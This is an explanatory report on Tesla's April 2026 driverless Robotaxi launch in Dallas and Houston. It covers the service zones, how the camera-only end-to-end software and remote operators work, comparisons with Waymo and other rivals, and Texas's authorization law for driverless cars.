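# Tesla's robotaxi launch in Dallas and Houston, April 2026

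## What did Tesla launch in Dallas and Houston on April 18, 2026?

On Saturday, April 18, 2026, Tesla opened its ride-hailing service, Robotaxi, in Dallas and Houston, the two largest metropolitan areas in Texas. The service began there with cars that had nobody in the front seats. People book rides through a phone app. The lowercase word "robotaxi" means any self-driving taxi. Tesla's cars were Model Y sport utility vehicles running software related to Full Self-Driving (FSD), the driving software it offers to owners of its cars. Tesla had already started the service in Austin in June 2025 and ran a version with human drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area.

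Tesla's official Robotaxi account announced the launch in a post on the social network X. According to Electrek's *Tesla launches ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston and Dallas with tiny geofences* (2026), the full text was "Robotaxi now rolling out in Dallas & Houston." The post included two videos, one from each city, of a Model Y in traffic with no driver or other employee in front, and two maps of the new zones' boundaries, as CTV News reported. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, reposted it and urged people to try the service. The post had passed 25 million views by the time Dallas Innovates' *Tesla Launches Robotaxis in Dallas and Houston* went online.

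Tesla did not disclose the fleet size or prices, whether an employee would ride in the cars, or when the zones might grow. It did not reply to questions from Axios about the Houston operation. Most of what anyone outside Tesla knew about the first days therefore came from riders and from Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website that counts robotaxis from sightings and rides that the public reports. That weekend it showed about one car in each city.

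The cars ran from 6 a.m. to 2 a.m. every day, and the app worked only on iPhones, according to EnergyCapital HTX's *Tesla's EV Robotaxis officially launch in Texas' largest metros*. Anyone with the app could request a car from inside one of the zones. According to Tesla's help page, *Robotaxi*, the rider enters a destination, sees an estimated fare and waiting time, and confirms. When the car arrives, the rider checks the license plate, gets in and taps a button to start the trip. The car waits seven minutes at the pickup point, after which Tesla may cancel the ride.

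FOX 4's *Tesla Robotaxi launches in Dallas* cites an introductory price from Tesla's website of $3.25 plus $1.00 a mile, and notes that the company had not yet released a permanent price list. The first fares were somewhat higher than this formula gives. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla rolls out robotaxi service in Dallas and Houston, without safety operators*, reported that one Dallas rider paid $6.15 for 2.25 miles, compared with $5.50 under the formula. The three Dallas rides that Robotaxi Tracker had logged by Monday morning averaged $7.96 for 3.5 miles, compared with $6.75 under the formula. Tesla's website said taxes and fees would be added, which may fully explain the difference, but three rides are too few to tell.

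### The two service areas

Tesla's robotaxis pick up and drop off riders only inside a mapped zone, which Tesla calls the service area and people in the industry often call a geofence. The app accepts only destinations inside this zone. The service area is therefore a fair guide to what a robotaxi service is useful for, and the two that Tesla drew in April were useful for quite different things.

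Tesla's Houston service zone covered part of northwest Harris County, including Jersey Village, Willowbrook and 5.5 miles of the road FM 1960, and was nearly 14 miles from downtown, according to Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026). A resident of Jersey Village could ride to the shops in Willowbrook but not to an office downtown. Axios found no explanation for the choice of suburbs and noted that other self-driving car companies in Houston had taken a different approach.

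The Dallas zone was central, running from downtown north to Northwest Highway. The Dallas Express' *Tesla Launches Unsupervised Robotaxi Service In Dallas* (2026) listed Highland Park, the rest of the Park Cities and Uptown among the neighborhoods inside it. Axios put all of downtown inside the boundary, while The Dallas Express included only parts of it. Under either account, riders could take short trips between offices, restaurants and homes.

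All figures for the size of these zones are outsiders' estimates from Tesla's maps. Estimates for Houston are 24 or 25 square miles. Robotaxi Tracker estimated 31 for Dallas, while Dnistran, in *Tesla’s Robotaxis Just Went Live In Dallas And Houston*, rounded both cities to about 30. These differences are unimportant and to be expected when people trace boundaries from an image.

The 25- and 31-square-mile zones covered less than 4 percent of Houston's land area and less than 10 percent of Dallas's, according to the Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH*. These shares slightly overstate the coverage of each city, because part of the Dallas zone was in Highland Park and part of the Houston zone was in Jersey Village, which are separate municipalities.

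Tesla also started small in Austin. According to Electrek, its original zone there covered about 20 square miles and had grown to roughly 245 by April 2026. The first zones in Dallas and Houston were each slightly larger than Austin's original one. On an earnings call four days after the launch, Musk said the limiting factor on the pace of expansion was "rigorous validation", meaning checking that the cars are safe in a new place before they carry passengers there (Alvarez, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*, 2026). He did not say why validation had led to these two zones in particular.

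### Austin and the Bay Area before April 2026

To see why empty front seats were news, it helps to know how Tesla had opened the service elsewhere.

The Austin service began on June 22, 2025, for invited customers. Its cars carried safety monitors (S&P Global, *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*, 2025), Tesla employees who ride in the car, watch how it drives and step in if something goes wrong. The monitor at first sat in the front passenger seat, leaving the driver's seat empty, and other Tesla vehicles followed some of the robotaxis. The service started on a modest scale. After the first day, the head of the program, Ashok Elluswamy, posted a photograph of the control room in which a screen showed 112 rides and 499 miles (Fortune, 2025).

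Later that year, Tesla moved its safety monitors in Austin. Teslarati's *Tesla adjusts Robotaxi safety monitor strategy in Austin with new service area* reported that after Tesla enlarged the Austin zone for the third time, the monitors sat with their hands closer to the steering wheel, as they did in California. This was a step backward for anyone who judged the program by how little human help the cars needed, although a person at the wheel can intervene faster than a person beside it.

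The first Austin rides with no employee in the car came on January 22, 2026, seven months after the service opened there. Musk had announced in December that Tesla was testing cars with nobody aboard. Elluswamy wrote that Tesla was starting with "a few" cars without monitors, mixed in with those that still had them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). There may have been fewer on the first day, since Robotaxi Tracker had found a single car doing all such rides, as InsideEVs later reported. When Tesla launched in Dallas and Houston, most of its Austin cars still carried a monitor.

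Tesla's Bay Area service opened in July 2025 with a human driver in every car because the law required one, according to Built In's *Tesla Robotaxis*. It still had drivers in November 2026, when Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* attributed this to California's rules. The drivers are employees who sit behind the wheel and supervise the software, so the Bay Area cars are not robotaxis in the ordinary sense of the word, despite the app's name. Tesla makes the same distinction in its first-quarter report to investors, *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), where a table marks the Bay Area "Safety Driver" and Austin, Dallas and Houston "Ramping Unsupervised".

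Tesla uses "unsupervised" to mean that no Tesla employee is in the car. The term came into use as the opposite of FSD (Supervised), the version of the software in customers' cars, which requires the owner to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla staff elsewhere may still have been watching when a passenger rode alone in a Model Y in Dallas. Dallas Innovates noted that Tesla had said before the launch that human operators drive its cars without safety monitors remotely when needed, and Electrek wrote that Tesla staff remotely supervised every car in the Austin fleet.

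### No monitored phase for the public

Dallas and Houston were the first cities that Tesla opened without a preliminary period in which the public rode with monitors. Alvarez made this the main point of the launch, and it is the strongest reason to treat the launch as more than an expansion to two more cities. In Austin, Tesla had carried passengers with an employee in the car for seven months before it began removing the monitors. Skipping that stage implies that Tesla was confident that what it had learned in one city would hold in another with different roads, signs and drivers. Tesla may well have tested in both cities beforehand with employees in the cars, but customers did not ride with them.

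Tesla dropped another precaution from the Austin opening as well. The June 2025 riders had come by invitation, and many of those who posted videos were known promoters of the company. In Dallas and Houston there was no guest list. (Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, had reached both cities in February, and it was letting riders in by invitation, a batch at a time, according to Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026).)

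On launch day, it was unclear whether safety monitors would ride in the cars. The videos showed empty front seats, but the cars that picked up customers could still have had an employee inside. Electrek could not tell from the post and reasonably guessed that monitors would probably ride along, since most Austin cars still had them. Dallas Innovates also listed the question as unanswered.

By Monday morning, April 20, Robotaxi Tracker showed one car in Dallas, with no employee aboard. It showed two in Houston, up from one, and EnergyCapital HTX reported that one of them had a monitor in the driver's seat. Tesla's launch post had not used the word "unsupervised", but on April 22 the company told investors that it had "launched unsupervised rides in both Dallas and Houston". A later count from the same tracker, published by Electrek, listed three verified unsupervised cars in each city and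 dated the start of unsupervised service in both to April 18.

Alvarez and FOX 4 both said the service was unsupervised from the first day. The available evidence supports that claim for Dallas, but it needs qualifying for Houston. Riders there could get a car with nobody in front, but at least one other Tesla in the zone had an employee at the wheel that first weekend or soon after. Robotaxi Tracker logs sightings as well as rides, so that second car, one of only two in the city, may have been carrying passengers or may have been on a test run without them.

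## How do the cars drive themselves, and how does this differ from Waymo's method?

Tesla's Robotaxi uses cameras and one large neural network to monitor the road, predict what other drivers will do, and steer and brake with nobody in the front seats. A neural network is a program that learns from examples instead of following rules that engineers write. Waymo, Tesla's main competitor in both cities, also uses laser and radar sensors and detailed maps. The two companies disagree about how much equipment a car needs to drive without a human, and about how much work each new city should take.

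### One trip through Tesla's system

Suppose a rider in downtown Dallas asks to go to a restaurant in Uptown. Navigation software picks the roads and turns, much as a phone's map app does. The network does the rest of the driving, including choosing lanes, setting speed, and responding to gaps in traffic and red lights.

Eight cameras on the Model Y cover every direction around the car. Since version 13 of FSD, the system has sampled the video about 36 times a second (Nebot and Berrio Perez, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, 2026). The network produces steering and acceleration commands from each set of images. At 30 miles an hour the car moves about 15 inches between samples, so small errors have little time to grow.

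Version 14 keeps a compressed record of the last several seconds because the newest images may miss something important, such as a cyclist briefly hidden behind a parked van. It also takes in sound from microphones, which can pick up a siren before the ambulance comes into view. Ashok Elluswamy told investors on an April call that the cars in Austin, Dallas and Houston ran variants of version 14.3, according to the transcript by Alvarez. The software runs on a computer in the car, and Musk said on the same call that a Tesla needs no cellular or Wi-Fi connection to drive safely.

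Nebot and Berrio Perez rate the software's close-range driving highly and its planning ahead less highly. They describe the supervised version, used in customers' cars, turning onto a main avenue too close to its next turn to cross the several lanes in between. A driver who knew the street would have chosen a different route or moved over sooner. An owner behind the wheel can step in, but a Robotaxi would probably miss the turn and take longer to finish the ride.

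Finding a place to stop at the end of a trip is hard. On the April call, Elluswamy said Tesla was still working on cars that dropped passengers off at slightly wrong places or blocked intersections. Musk said that much of what limited a wider rollout was convenience, because the cars were so cautious that they got stuck. Some would not cross a railroad. Others waited at a red light that never changed, or kept circling a block because construction had closed the next road on their route. In Austin, by Musk's account, a dozen or more Robotaxis once lined up in a left-turn lane behind a bus that a Waymo car had hit. Musk does not count these as direct safety issues, but a line of stopped cars can delay an ambulance, and hesitating at a railroad crossing can be dangerous.

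### What "end-to-end" means

For two decades, most developers of self-driving cars divided the job among separate pieces of software, called modules. The first finds and labels the objects around the car. The second predicts where each will be over the next few seconds. A planning module chooses a safe path, and a control module turns the path into movements of the steering wheel, accelerator and brakes.

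This division makes faults easier to find, because engineers can test and replace each module separately. But each module passes on only what its designers thought to include. If the first one outputs "pedestrian, 60 feet ahead, standing still", the planner has no information about the fact that the pedestrian is looking at a bus across the street that is about to leave. Engineers also wrote many of the planning rules by hand, and no set of rules covers every odd situation in a city. Each kind of odd situation is rare, but there are so many kinds that a car meets one fairly often, which people in the field call the long-tail problem.

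An end-to-end system replaces the modules with one network that turns camera images into driving commands. Training adjusts the whole network at once, so its early stages learn to pick out whatever helps with driving, including cues that nobody labeled. Tesla made this change with version 12 of FSD in 2024, which removed thousands of lines of hand-written code. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 14 is about 30 times larger than version 12. They are less certain about its internal structure, but cite reports that it may contain several specialized networks and a mechanism that chooses among them.

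Developers of such systems commonly train them in two stages. In the first, called imitation learning, the network learns from recordings of human driving to predict how the driver used the wheel and pedals. The cars can feel natural to ride in because they have picked up human driving habits. Imitation also limits them, because rare emergencies hardly appear in the recordings and people handle them inconsistently.

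The second stage concentrates on those rare cases. Engineers collect difficult moments from the cars on the road, add simulated ones, and have the network try different responses. A scoring rule rewards wide safety margins, smooth driving and little need for human help, and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. This method, called reinforcement learning, can in principle make the network drive better than the people it first copied. Its results depend on how closely the simulation matches real streets and how well the score reflects what people want from a driver. Musk said the cars got stuck because Tesla had programmed them "for maximum safety", and a car that will not cross a railroad is an example of the problems that can arise when caution outweighs everything else.

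A single network's mistakes are harder to trace. If a modular car brakes for no reason, engineers can check whether it detected an object that was not there. With an end-to-end car, they have the video, the braking and a very large number of learned values in between. Developers recover some of this information by having the network also output a readable picture of the scene, such as which spaces it treats as occupied. In its own design, the chipmaker NVIDIA also runs the network alongside a conventional rule-based system that takes over when confidence in the network drops.

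Waymo's software also relies heavily on neural networks, so using machine learning doesn't in itself distinguish it from Tesla's. The clearer differences are in the sensors, the maps and the job of the remote support staff.

### What the remote staff do

A car with an empty front seat may still have human help. Every major company that runs self-driving cars employs remote operators, who can guide a car, talk to its riders or, in some cases, drive it.

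Most of what the public knows about the remote operators comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026 to ask how their remote staff worked. Tesla replied on March 26, three weeks before the launch in Dallas and Houston. NDTV reported that Tesla's operators are its own employees and work in Austin and Palo Alto, California. They help when a rider asks or the car's software sends a request. Across the industry, this usually means answering a question for the car, such as whether it may go around an obstacle, while the software keeps control of the steering and brakes.

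Tesla also lets its operators drive the cars. According to TechSpot, they may take over only when a car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Tesla described this as a last resort for rare cases.

The low speed matters because video takes time to reach the operator and commands take time to return. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about four and a half feet at 10 miles an hour and almost 18 feet at 40. The speed limit therefore reduces the danger but does not remove it, and some of the collisions Tesla has reported happened under remote control. Tesla did not give the senator an average or worst-case figure for its delay.

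Other companies rule out remote driving altogether. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gave a good reason. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the design allows no remote control of steering, braking or acceleration, so neither employees nor outsiders can drive a truck from afar. An attacker could try to use any channel that lets staff steer a car. But a remote operator may be able to drive a stuck Model Y out of an intersection in a minute, when otherwise everyone would wait for an employee to arrive. This is a real benefit, because Tesla's cars got stuck often enough for Musk to bring it up with investors.

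Waymo's remote staff mainly advise the cars rather than drive them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they do not watch the cars continuously. A car sends a request, a person answers, and the software decides whether to use the answer. In February 2026, about 70 of these agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. The exception is Waymo's US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and other emergencies and could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

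Waymo's remote assistance also has problems. Its chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that some of the staff are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Senator Markey's office found that half of the staff were abroad, that they needed a local driver's license but not an American one, and that their connection was slower, at 250 milliseconds each way compared with 150 for staff in the United States. Federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote agent, although Waymo had assured Markey that its software could reject a bad suggestion.

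It is harder to say how closely Tesla watches its cars. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a system in Austin that let operators observe the cars and potentially intervene, but neither they nor Electrek say how many cars there were per employee. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often remote staff step in, which is the figure that would matter most. Without it, nobody outside Tesla can tell whether a Model Y in Dallas went weeks without help or needed it on every other trip. With only one or two cars in a city, Tesla could have assigned a full-time observer to each car in April 2026 at little cost, and riders would have noticed no difference. With thousands of cars, that would cost about as much as hiring drivers.

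### Waymo's sensors, maps and preparation

Waymo's newest system combines 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to Potter, in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*. The Jaguar cars that Waymo was running in Dallas in April carried an earlier set of sensors. Lidar measures the distance to surfaces by timing how long pulses of laser light take to return. Radar does the same with radio waves and also measures how fast an object is approaching. A camera measures neither distance nor speed directly, so software has to work out distance from the picture.

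A Waymo car also carries a detailed map of its service area, with the exact positions of lanes, curbs, signs and signals. It compares what its sensors detect with the map to work out its position to within inches. The map also makes driving easier because it includes things the cameras can't see yet, such as a stop sign behind a tree. But someone has to survey every street and keep the map up to date.

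Before opening in a city, Waymo tests in simulation and on local roads. It then starts with a limited zone and expands it in stages, when data from that city meet numerical targets. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe this sequence in Austin, where Waymo began carrying passengers in March 2025, three months before Tesla.

### Are cameras enough?

Cost is the best argument for Tesla's method. Nebot and Berrio Perez estimate that the hardware in a Waymo car costs roughly ten times as much as that in a comparable Tesla, which slows the growth of Waymo's fleet. Tesla already builds Model Ys in large numbers, and its customers' cars collect training data every day. If cameras are sufficient, Tesla could serve towns where a more expensive car would never pay for itself.

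The cost argument has weakened over time. In 2019 Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" and said that anyone who relied on it was doomed. Potter reports that the carmaker Rivian now puts the price of a lidar sensor at "a few hundred dollars" per vehicle. A full set for a robotaxi costs more, and so do the maps, but the sensor's price alone no longer explains why Tesla leaves it out. Musk's other reason is that sensor readings sometimes conflict, and the software must then choose which to use. This is a real engineering problem, but Waymo responds that a conflict is useful because it reveals that one of the sensors may be wrong.

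The case for Waymo's method rests on redundancy, meaning that one part can do the job when another fails. This works only if the parts fail for different reasons. Low sun that blinds one of a Tesla's cameras will also blind any other that faces the same way, whereas lidar supplies its own light and radar doesn't need any. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, says that camera-only systems have "a safety curve that flattens out way too early", meaning that more data and training eventually stop making them safer. Dolgov has an obvious interest in making this claim, and nobody can test it properly until a camera-only fleet has driven many millions of miles without people on board.

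Glare, darkness and rain are where the argument has practical consequences.

Musk's answer to glare was a technique called direct photon counting, which gives the network the camera sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed image. An analyst reminded Musk on the April call that Tesla had presented this as a breakthrough a year earlier. The analyst then asked about a filing by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, which showed that the agency was still waiting to hear when Tesla had introduced the fix and in how many vehicles. Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president for vehicle engineering, replied that the company had changed its cameras some months before and that the filing concerned older vehicles. Elluswamy added that recent software makes FSD unavailable if a camera's view is obscured, for example by residue on the glass. This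 is a sensible precaution, but it also supports the argument for redundancy, because a car with only cameras has no backup when they are blocked.

By October 2026, darkness was limiting the service. Potter reports that Tesla had cut its closing time to 10 p.m. in all its markets, down from 2 a.m. at the Dallas and Houston launch. On October 3 Musk extended the hours in Austin to 11 p.m. and explained why they were not longer: "Literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark." He maintained in the same week that cameras "can see very well in the dark" with the right software, but the closing time is better evidence of how well Tesla's system handles darkness. Lidar would help with this problem because it detects objects by their shape and distance and doesn't need them to contrast with the road. NHTSA was meanwhile investigating 3.2 million Teslas over crashes in poor visibility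 with FSD in use. Those were mostly customers' cars, but they use the same kind of cameras as the robotaxis.

Tesla interrupted rides in Austin for bad weather in the service's early months, and it is unclear whether it still suspends the service when it rains. In October, Musk named pets at night as the main problem, but he was explaining the service's closing time, so his remark is only weak evidence that weather had become a smaller concern. Suspensions for rain would matter to anyone who depends on the service in Houston, which gets frequent heavy downpours.

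Bad weather can still disrupt Waymo's service, even though its cars have more sensors. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that the company paused its service there in November 2026 after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Lidar can measure the surface of a puddle very precisely but reveal little about its depth.

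Construction zones trouble both companies' cars. Tesla's circled the block, and on November 5, 2026, three of Waymo's entered a construction zone on a California freeway. Six days later, the state banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market that had them, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. Its Dallas rides were on city streets and continued. A detailed map is least useful where workers have just moved the lanes, though the state did not blame the maps. The car has to understand cones, signs and people with flags there, and more sensors only partly help with that.

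### Does the software work anywhere?

Tesla also argues that its cars need no special preparation for each city. On the April call, Musk predicted that improvements to FSD would make the unsupervised version available "anywhere in the world that it is legal to do so". If that is right, Tesla has a large advantage over a company that must survey every street first.

Some of the evidence supports Musk. Tesla used essentially the same software in Austin, Dallas and Houston, and Musk said the Bay Area's software came from the same source. The supervised version works for customers across North America and in South Korea, and Tesla adapted it to Australia and New Zealand, where people drive on the left. A system that depended on a detailed map of each street could hardly have spread so widely.

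But all those customers have to watch the road and take over when something goes wrong. For them, software that handles 99 trips out of 100 works very well. In a Robotaxi, the hundredth trip may end in a crash or a blocked intersection. Driving anywhere with a person supervising is therefore a much easier standard to meet than driving anywhere with nobody at the wheel, and Musk tends to move between the two claims without distinguishing them.

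Tesla's precautions are reasonable, and they show that Tesla recognizes that places differ in ways its software does not yet handle by itself. It confined the cars to a small part of each city. Asked when customers' cars would get the unsupervised version, Musk said that Tesla would release it gradually, as it confirmed that each area was safe, because a city may have an unusually complex intersection, poor road markings or difficult weather. Elluswamy expected the American software to work in other countries "provided we were able to add the data from the local regions".

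Elluswamy described how Tesla decides that an area is ready. Employees drive test cars around the United States with the software on. Whenever one of them takes over, engineers use simulators to work out what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the car would have stopped safely or hit something. Tesla weighs these results with its other measurements when deciding whether to expand. This is a sound way to learn from supervised driving, though it depends on how faithfully the simulator reproduces other drivers and pedestrians. The analyst who had asked about glare also asked how Tesla was doing on measures such as miles per intervention and miles per accident. Elluswamy said Tesla tracked basically all of them but gave no numbers.

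Tesla could not have replaced this work by running a few cars in the new zones. Its benchmark for ordinary American driving is about one major collision per 700,000 miles off the highway, and a car that covers 200 miles a day would need more than nine years to drive that far. The first cars in Dallas and Houston could reveal awkward pickup points and confusing intersections within weeks, but they could provide almost no evidence about serious crashes. Tesla has to get that evidence from the miles that other people's cars drive under supervision, which totaled nearly 10 billion by April 2026.

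By late August, Tesla's Dallas zone was 158 percent larger than the previous one, according to a map comparison reposted by Musk and described in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla's Dallas Robotaxi Zone Is Now 158% Larger Than Before* (2026). Tesla enlarged the Houston zone in October, although *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) pointed out that the company had only 34 cars to cover it. By November, Tesla was also serving Fort Worth, San Antonio, Tampa, Orlando and Miami. Kothari attributes the focus on Texas and Florida to their lighter regulation, which explains why Tesla chose those states but not why it covered only part of each city.

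On this evidence, Tesla's software needs less preparation than Waymo's to work in a new city, an advantage that may become large. Tesla must still check that the car is safe there with nobody at the wheel, and its procedure looks surprisingly like Waymo's: simulation, test drives, a small zone and then a larger one.

### The competition in Dallas and Houston

Waymo's driverless service started two months before Tesla's in both cities. Dnistran reported that it covered 48 square miles in Dallas, about 50% more than Tesla's, with 16 Jaguar I-Pace cars. In Houston it covered 23 square miles and, according to Robotaxi Tracker, had one car. Waymo's riders still needed an invitation, so few of them could report cars, and the count may well have been too low.

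Tesla's and Waymo's Houston zones were almost equal in size but far apart. Waymo covered downtown, Montrose and the Heights, according to Axios, while Tesla operated only in the suburbs. The two companies were hardly competing for riders there in April, since no trip was available on both services.

Nationally the gap was much wider. Each week in February 2026, Waymo provided over 400,000 rides and its cars drove more than four million miles. That works out to about 19 rides a day per car. By June it was operating in 11 metropolitan areas, and by October it had more than 4,000 cars, a third more than in February. If each car was still providing as many rides, the total would have been more than 530,000 a week, but this is a rough estimate, not a company figure.

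The self-driving company Avride offers a third service in Dallas, through Uber's app. NHTSA has opened an inquiry into Avride.

Houston is due to get another robotaxi service by mid-2027, according to Gil (2026) in *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi*. Uber plans to open it with Lucid, an electric carmaker, and Nuro, which develops self-driving software. It would be the partners' second market after the San Francisco Bay Area. The car is the Lucid Gravity, a large SUV with cameras, lidar and radar, some of them in a ring on the roof. Nuro's system is designed for Level 4 automation, which means the car needs no human driver within defined conditions and can bring itself to a safe stop.

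Test cars for this service were already on Houston's streets when Tesla launched. By June the partners had nearly 100 of them in California and Texas and were testing on public roads with human supervisors on board. Uber had also secured a Houston site for a 50,000-square-foot depot with 40 fast chargers and 15 maintenance bays, and planned to start construction in early 2027. The three companies intend to build at least 35,000 cars in all. Those cars will carry lidar, as Waymo's and Avride's do, so Tesla is the only company in either city relying on cameras alone.

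## What did the law require of a driverless taxi in Texas?

On launch day, Texas did not require Tesla to get approval before sending out cars with nobody in the front seats. Each car had to meet five conditions, and no official checked beforehand that it did. The Legislature had already passed a stricter law, but companies did not have to comply until May 28, 2026, 40 days after the launch. That law requires companies to get authorization from the state, which must grant it to any company that files the required statements about its cars.

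### The rules on April 18

The five conditions come from the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to automated motor vehicles*, also known as Senate Bill 2205. It became law on June 15, 2017, according to a federal summary, the Alternative Fuels Data Center's *Automated Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation Support*, and took effect that September 1. It let a car drive itself in Texas "regardless of whether a human operator is physically present in the vehicle", provided that:

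- the car could obey the state's traffic laws;
- its manufacturer had fitted a recording device;
- its automated driving system (ADS), the legal term for a system that does all the driving within set conditions, complied with federal law and federal vehicle safety standards;
- its owner had registered and titled it in Texas;
- it had the liability insurance that Texas law requires.

An ordinary new car meets most of these conditions. Only the first concerns how well the car drives, and the statute did not assign any agency to check it. If a driverless car ran a red light, the owner of the driving system counted as the operator, so Tesla would have been responsible for the ticket.

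Cities had almost no say because the statute barred them from imposing "a franchise or other regulation" on the operation of self-driving cars. Neither Dallas nor Houston could cap the number of robotaxis downtown, require a permit or limit their hours. City police could still enforce ordinary traffic law against them. In 2021 the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3026* restated that state law alone governs the operation of these cars, "including any commercial use".

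### Senate Bill 2807

The stricter law is *S.B. No. 2807*, which the Texas Legislature passed in 2025. It seems to have started as a trucking bill. The sponsor's statement in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) is only about whether trucking companies can install safety equipment without turning their contractors into employees, so the House probably added the driverless-car provisions when it amended the bill in late May.

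The House passed the bill 96 to 42, four votes short of the two-thirds needed for it to take effect immediately, so it took effect on September 1, 2025. Only one House member had voted against the 2017 driverless-car bill, though some of the 42 may have been objecting to the newer bill's trucking provisions.

The Act required two state agencies to write detailed rules, and no one had to comply until 90 days after those rules took effect. The last of them took effect on February 27, 2026, which made May 28 the first day of enforcement. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) issues the authorizations. Its *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026), dated April 21, three days after Tesla's launch, announced that the department was accepting applications.

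The Act does not explicitly state that the 2017 rules stayed in force in the meantime, but that is the natural reading. Whether they did makes little difference, because the new version keeps all five conditions.

The delay applied only to the driving rules. Since September 2025, the state's ride-hailing law has covered companies that take app bookings for rides in self-driving cars, as it covers Uber. The Act also exempted these cars from that law's four-door requirement, which would matter later for Tesla's two-seat Cybercab.

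### What an operator certifies

A company applies online for authorization and gives its contact details and the identification number, year, make and model of every car. It then signs a statement that each car meets the five conditions from 2017 and a new sixth condition, that the car can reach a "minimal risk condition" if its driving system fails. This means a stable stop that makes a collision less likely. To meet the insurance condition, a robotaxi now needs the coverage that Texas requires for ride-hailing drivers. The application is free and the authorization never expires, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. People who use a self-driving car for personal trips do not need authorization.

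The company must also certify that it has given the Texas Department of Public Safety, the state police agency, a plan for firefighters, police and ambulance crews. The plan must explain how to reach a support specialist while the car is in operation, how to move and tow the car safely, and how to tell whether it is driving itself. The department's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 of these plans from 16 companies, including Tesla. The Act itself does not require anyone to approve the plans.

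The state relies on the company's own statement that it meets these requirements. TxDMV must approve any application it has verified as complete. A robotaxi doesn't have to pass any equivalent of the driving test that Texas requires of a 16-year-old. No state examiner rides in the car, reviews the software or looks at the crash record.

Several commenters asked TxDMV to require more of companies when it was writing its rules, and TxDMV's *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) records its answers. One member of the public wanted a driving test, and the City of Dallas wanted crash histories. The City of Austin wanted companies to disclose their cars' level of automation and whether the cars lacked driver controls. It also asked what data cities would get on local fleet sizes and on the crashes that companies already report to federal regulators. TxDMV turned all of this down as outside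 its powers. It was probably right, because the Act lists what an application must contain and includes none of these things, so only the Legislature could add them.

Austin got one clarification, that adding a car to a fleet counts as a change the company must report within 30 days. The state's list of vehicles can therefore be up to a month out of date.

Austin also asked whether a car with a remote operator counts as driverless. It does, because the Act defines a human driver as a person in the vehicle. Tesla therefore needs an authorization even for a car that an employee sometimes steers from Palo Alto. A company might not need one for a ride with a safety monitor in the car, because the Act treats "monitoring the vehicle and the roadway" as part of driving, so the monitor might count as a human driver.

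### Tesla's authorization

Tesla Robotaxi, LLC appeared in the state's records as an authorized operator on May 28, the first day the law required authorization, according to EVMagz. It had registered 42 cars, apparently all Model Ys. There is little sign that Tesla hurried to open in Dallas and Houston under the old rules, since waiting for the new ones would have delayed it by less than six weeks.

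The 2017 statute allowed commercial service from the start, and Tesla had been carrying customers in Austin with no employee aboard since January. EVMagz therefore overstated the change when it called the authorization a significant milestone and described the earlier Texas rules as focused largely on tests and pilot projects. The authorization is evidence that Tesla filed complete paperwork, but it gives passengers no new information about how the car drives.

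The Act authorizes cars capable of at least Level 4 automation, so by applying, Tesla declared that its Texas Model Ys need no human driver under defined conditions.

### How Texas can take a car off the road

Operating commercially without an authorization is a Class B misdemeanor, and each day counts as a separate offense. TxDMV can also act against an authorized company for bad paperwork or dangerous cars, and it can act faster on the paperwork. If a company fails to update its documents or ignores a request for current ones, TxDMV can suspend its authorization immediately.

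For a dangerous car, the Act sets out a longer process:

1. TxDMV sends the company a notice with its evidence and gives it a "reasonable period" to fix the problem.
2. The company fixes the problem, certifies that it has done so and explains how. If it does this in time, TxDMV takes no further action.
3. If the company does not, TxDMV issues a decision to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict the authorization. The company has 10 days to ask for a review, and TxDMV has another 10 to complete it. The penalty takes effect only when the decision is final.
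4. The company can then request a hearing before a separate state office. If that office does not hold one within 60 days of the final decision, the company automatically gets its authorization back.

The second step also relies on the company's word. The City of Dallas had asked for strong safeguards to suspend an operator quickly, and TxDMV pointed to its power to demand updated documents within five days when it suspects a safety problem. This roundabout way to stop a dangerous car works only if the company misses the deadline.

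The threshold is also high. Under the Act, a car endangers the public only if its driving has caused or is likely to cause "serious bodily injury", which in Texas law means roughly an injury that risks death or does lasting damage. Anyone can report a car online through the complaint process announced in TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026), but the department warns that it is unlikely to take administrative action over anything less. A Model Y that stops in an intersection and holds up traffic for ten minutes would probably not qualify. Cases like that are left to the police, who can enforce traffic law on the spot and send the citation to the authorization holder.

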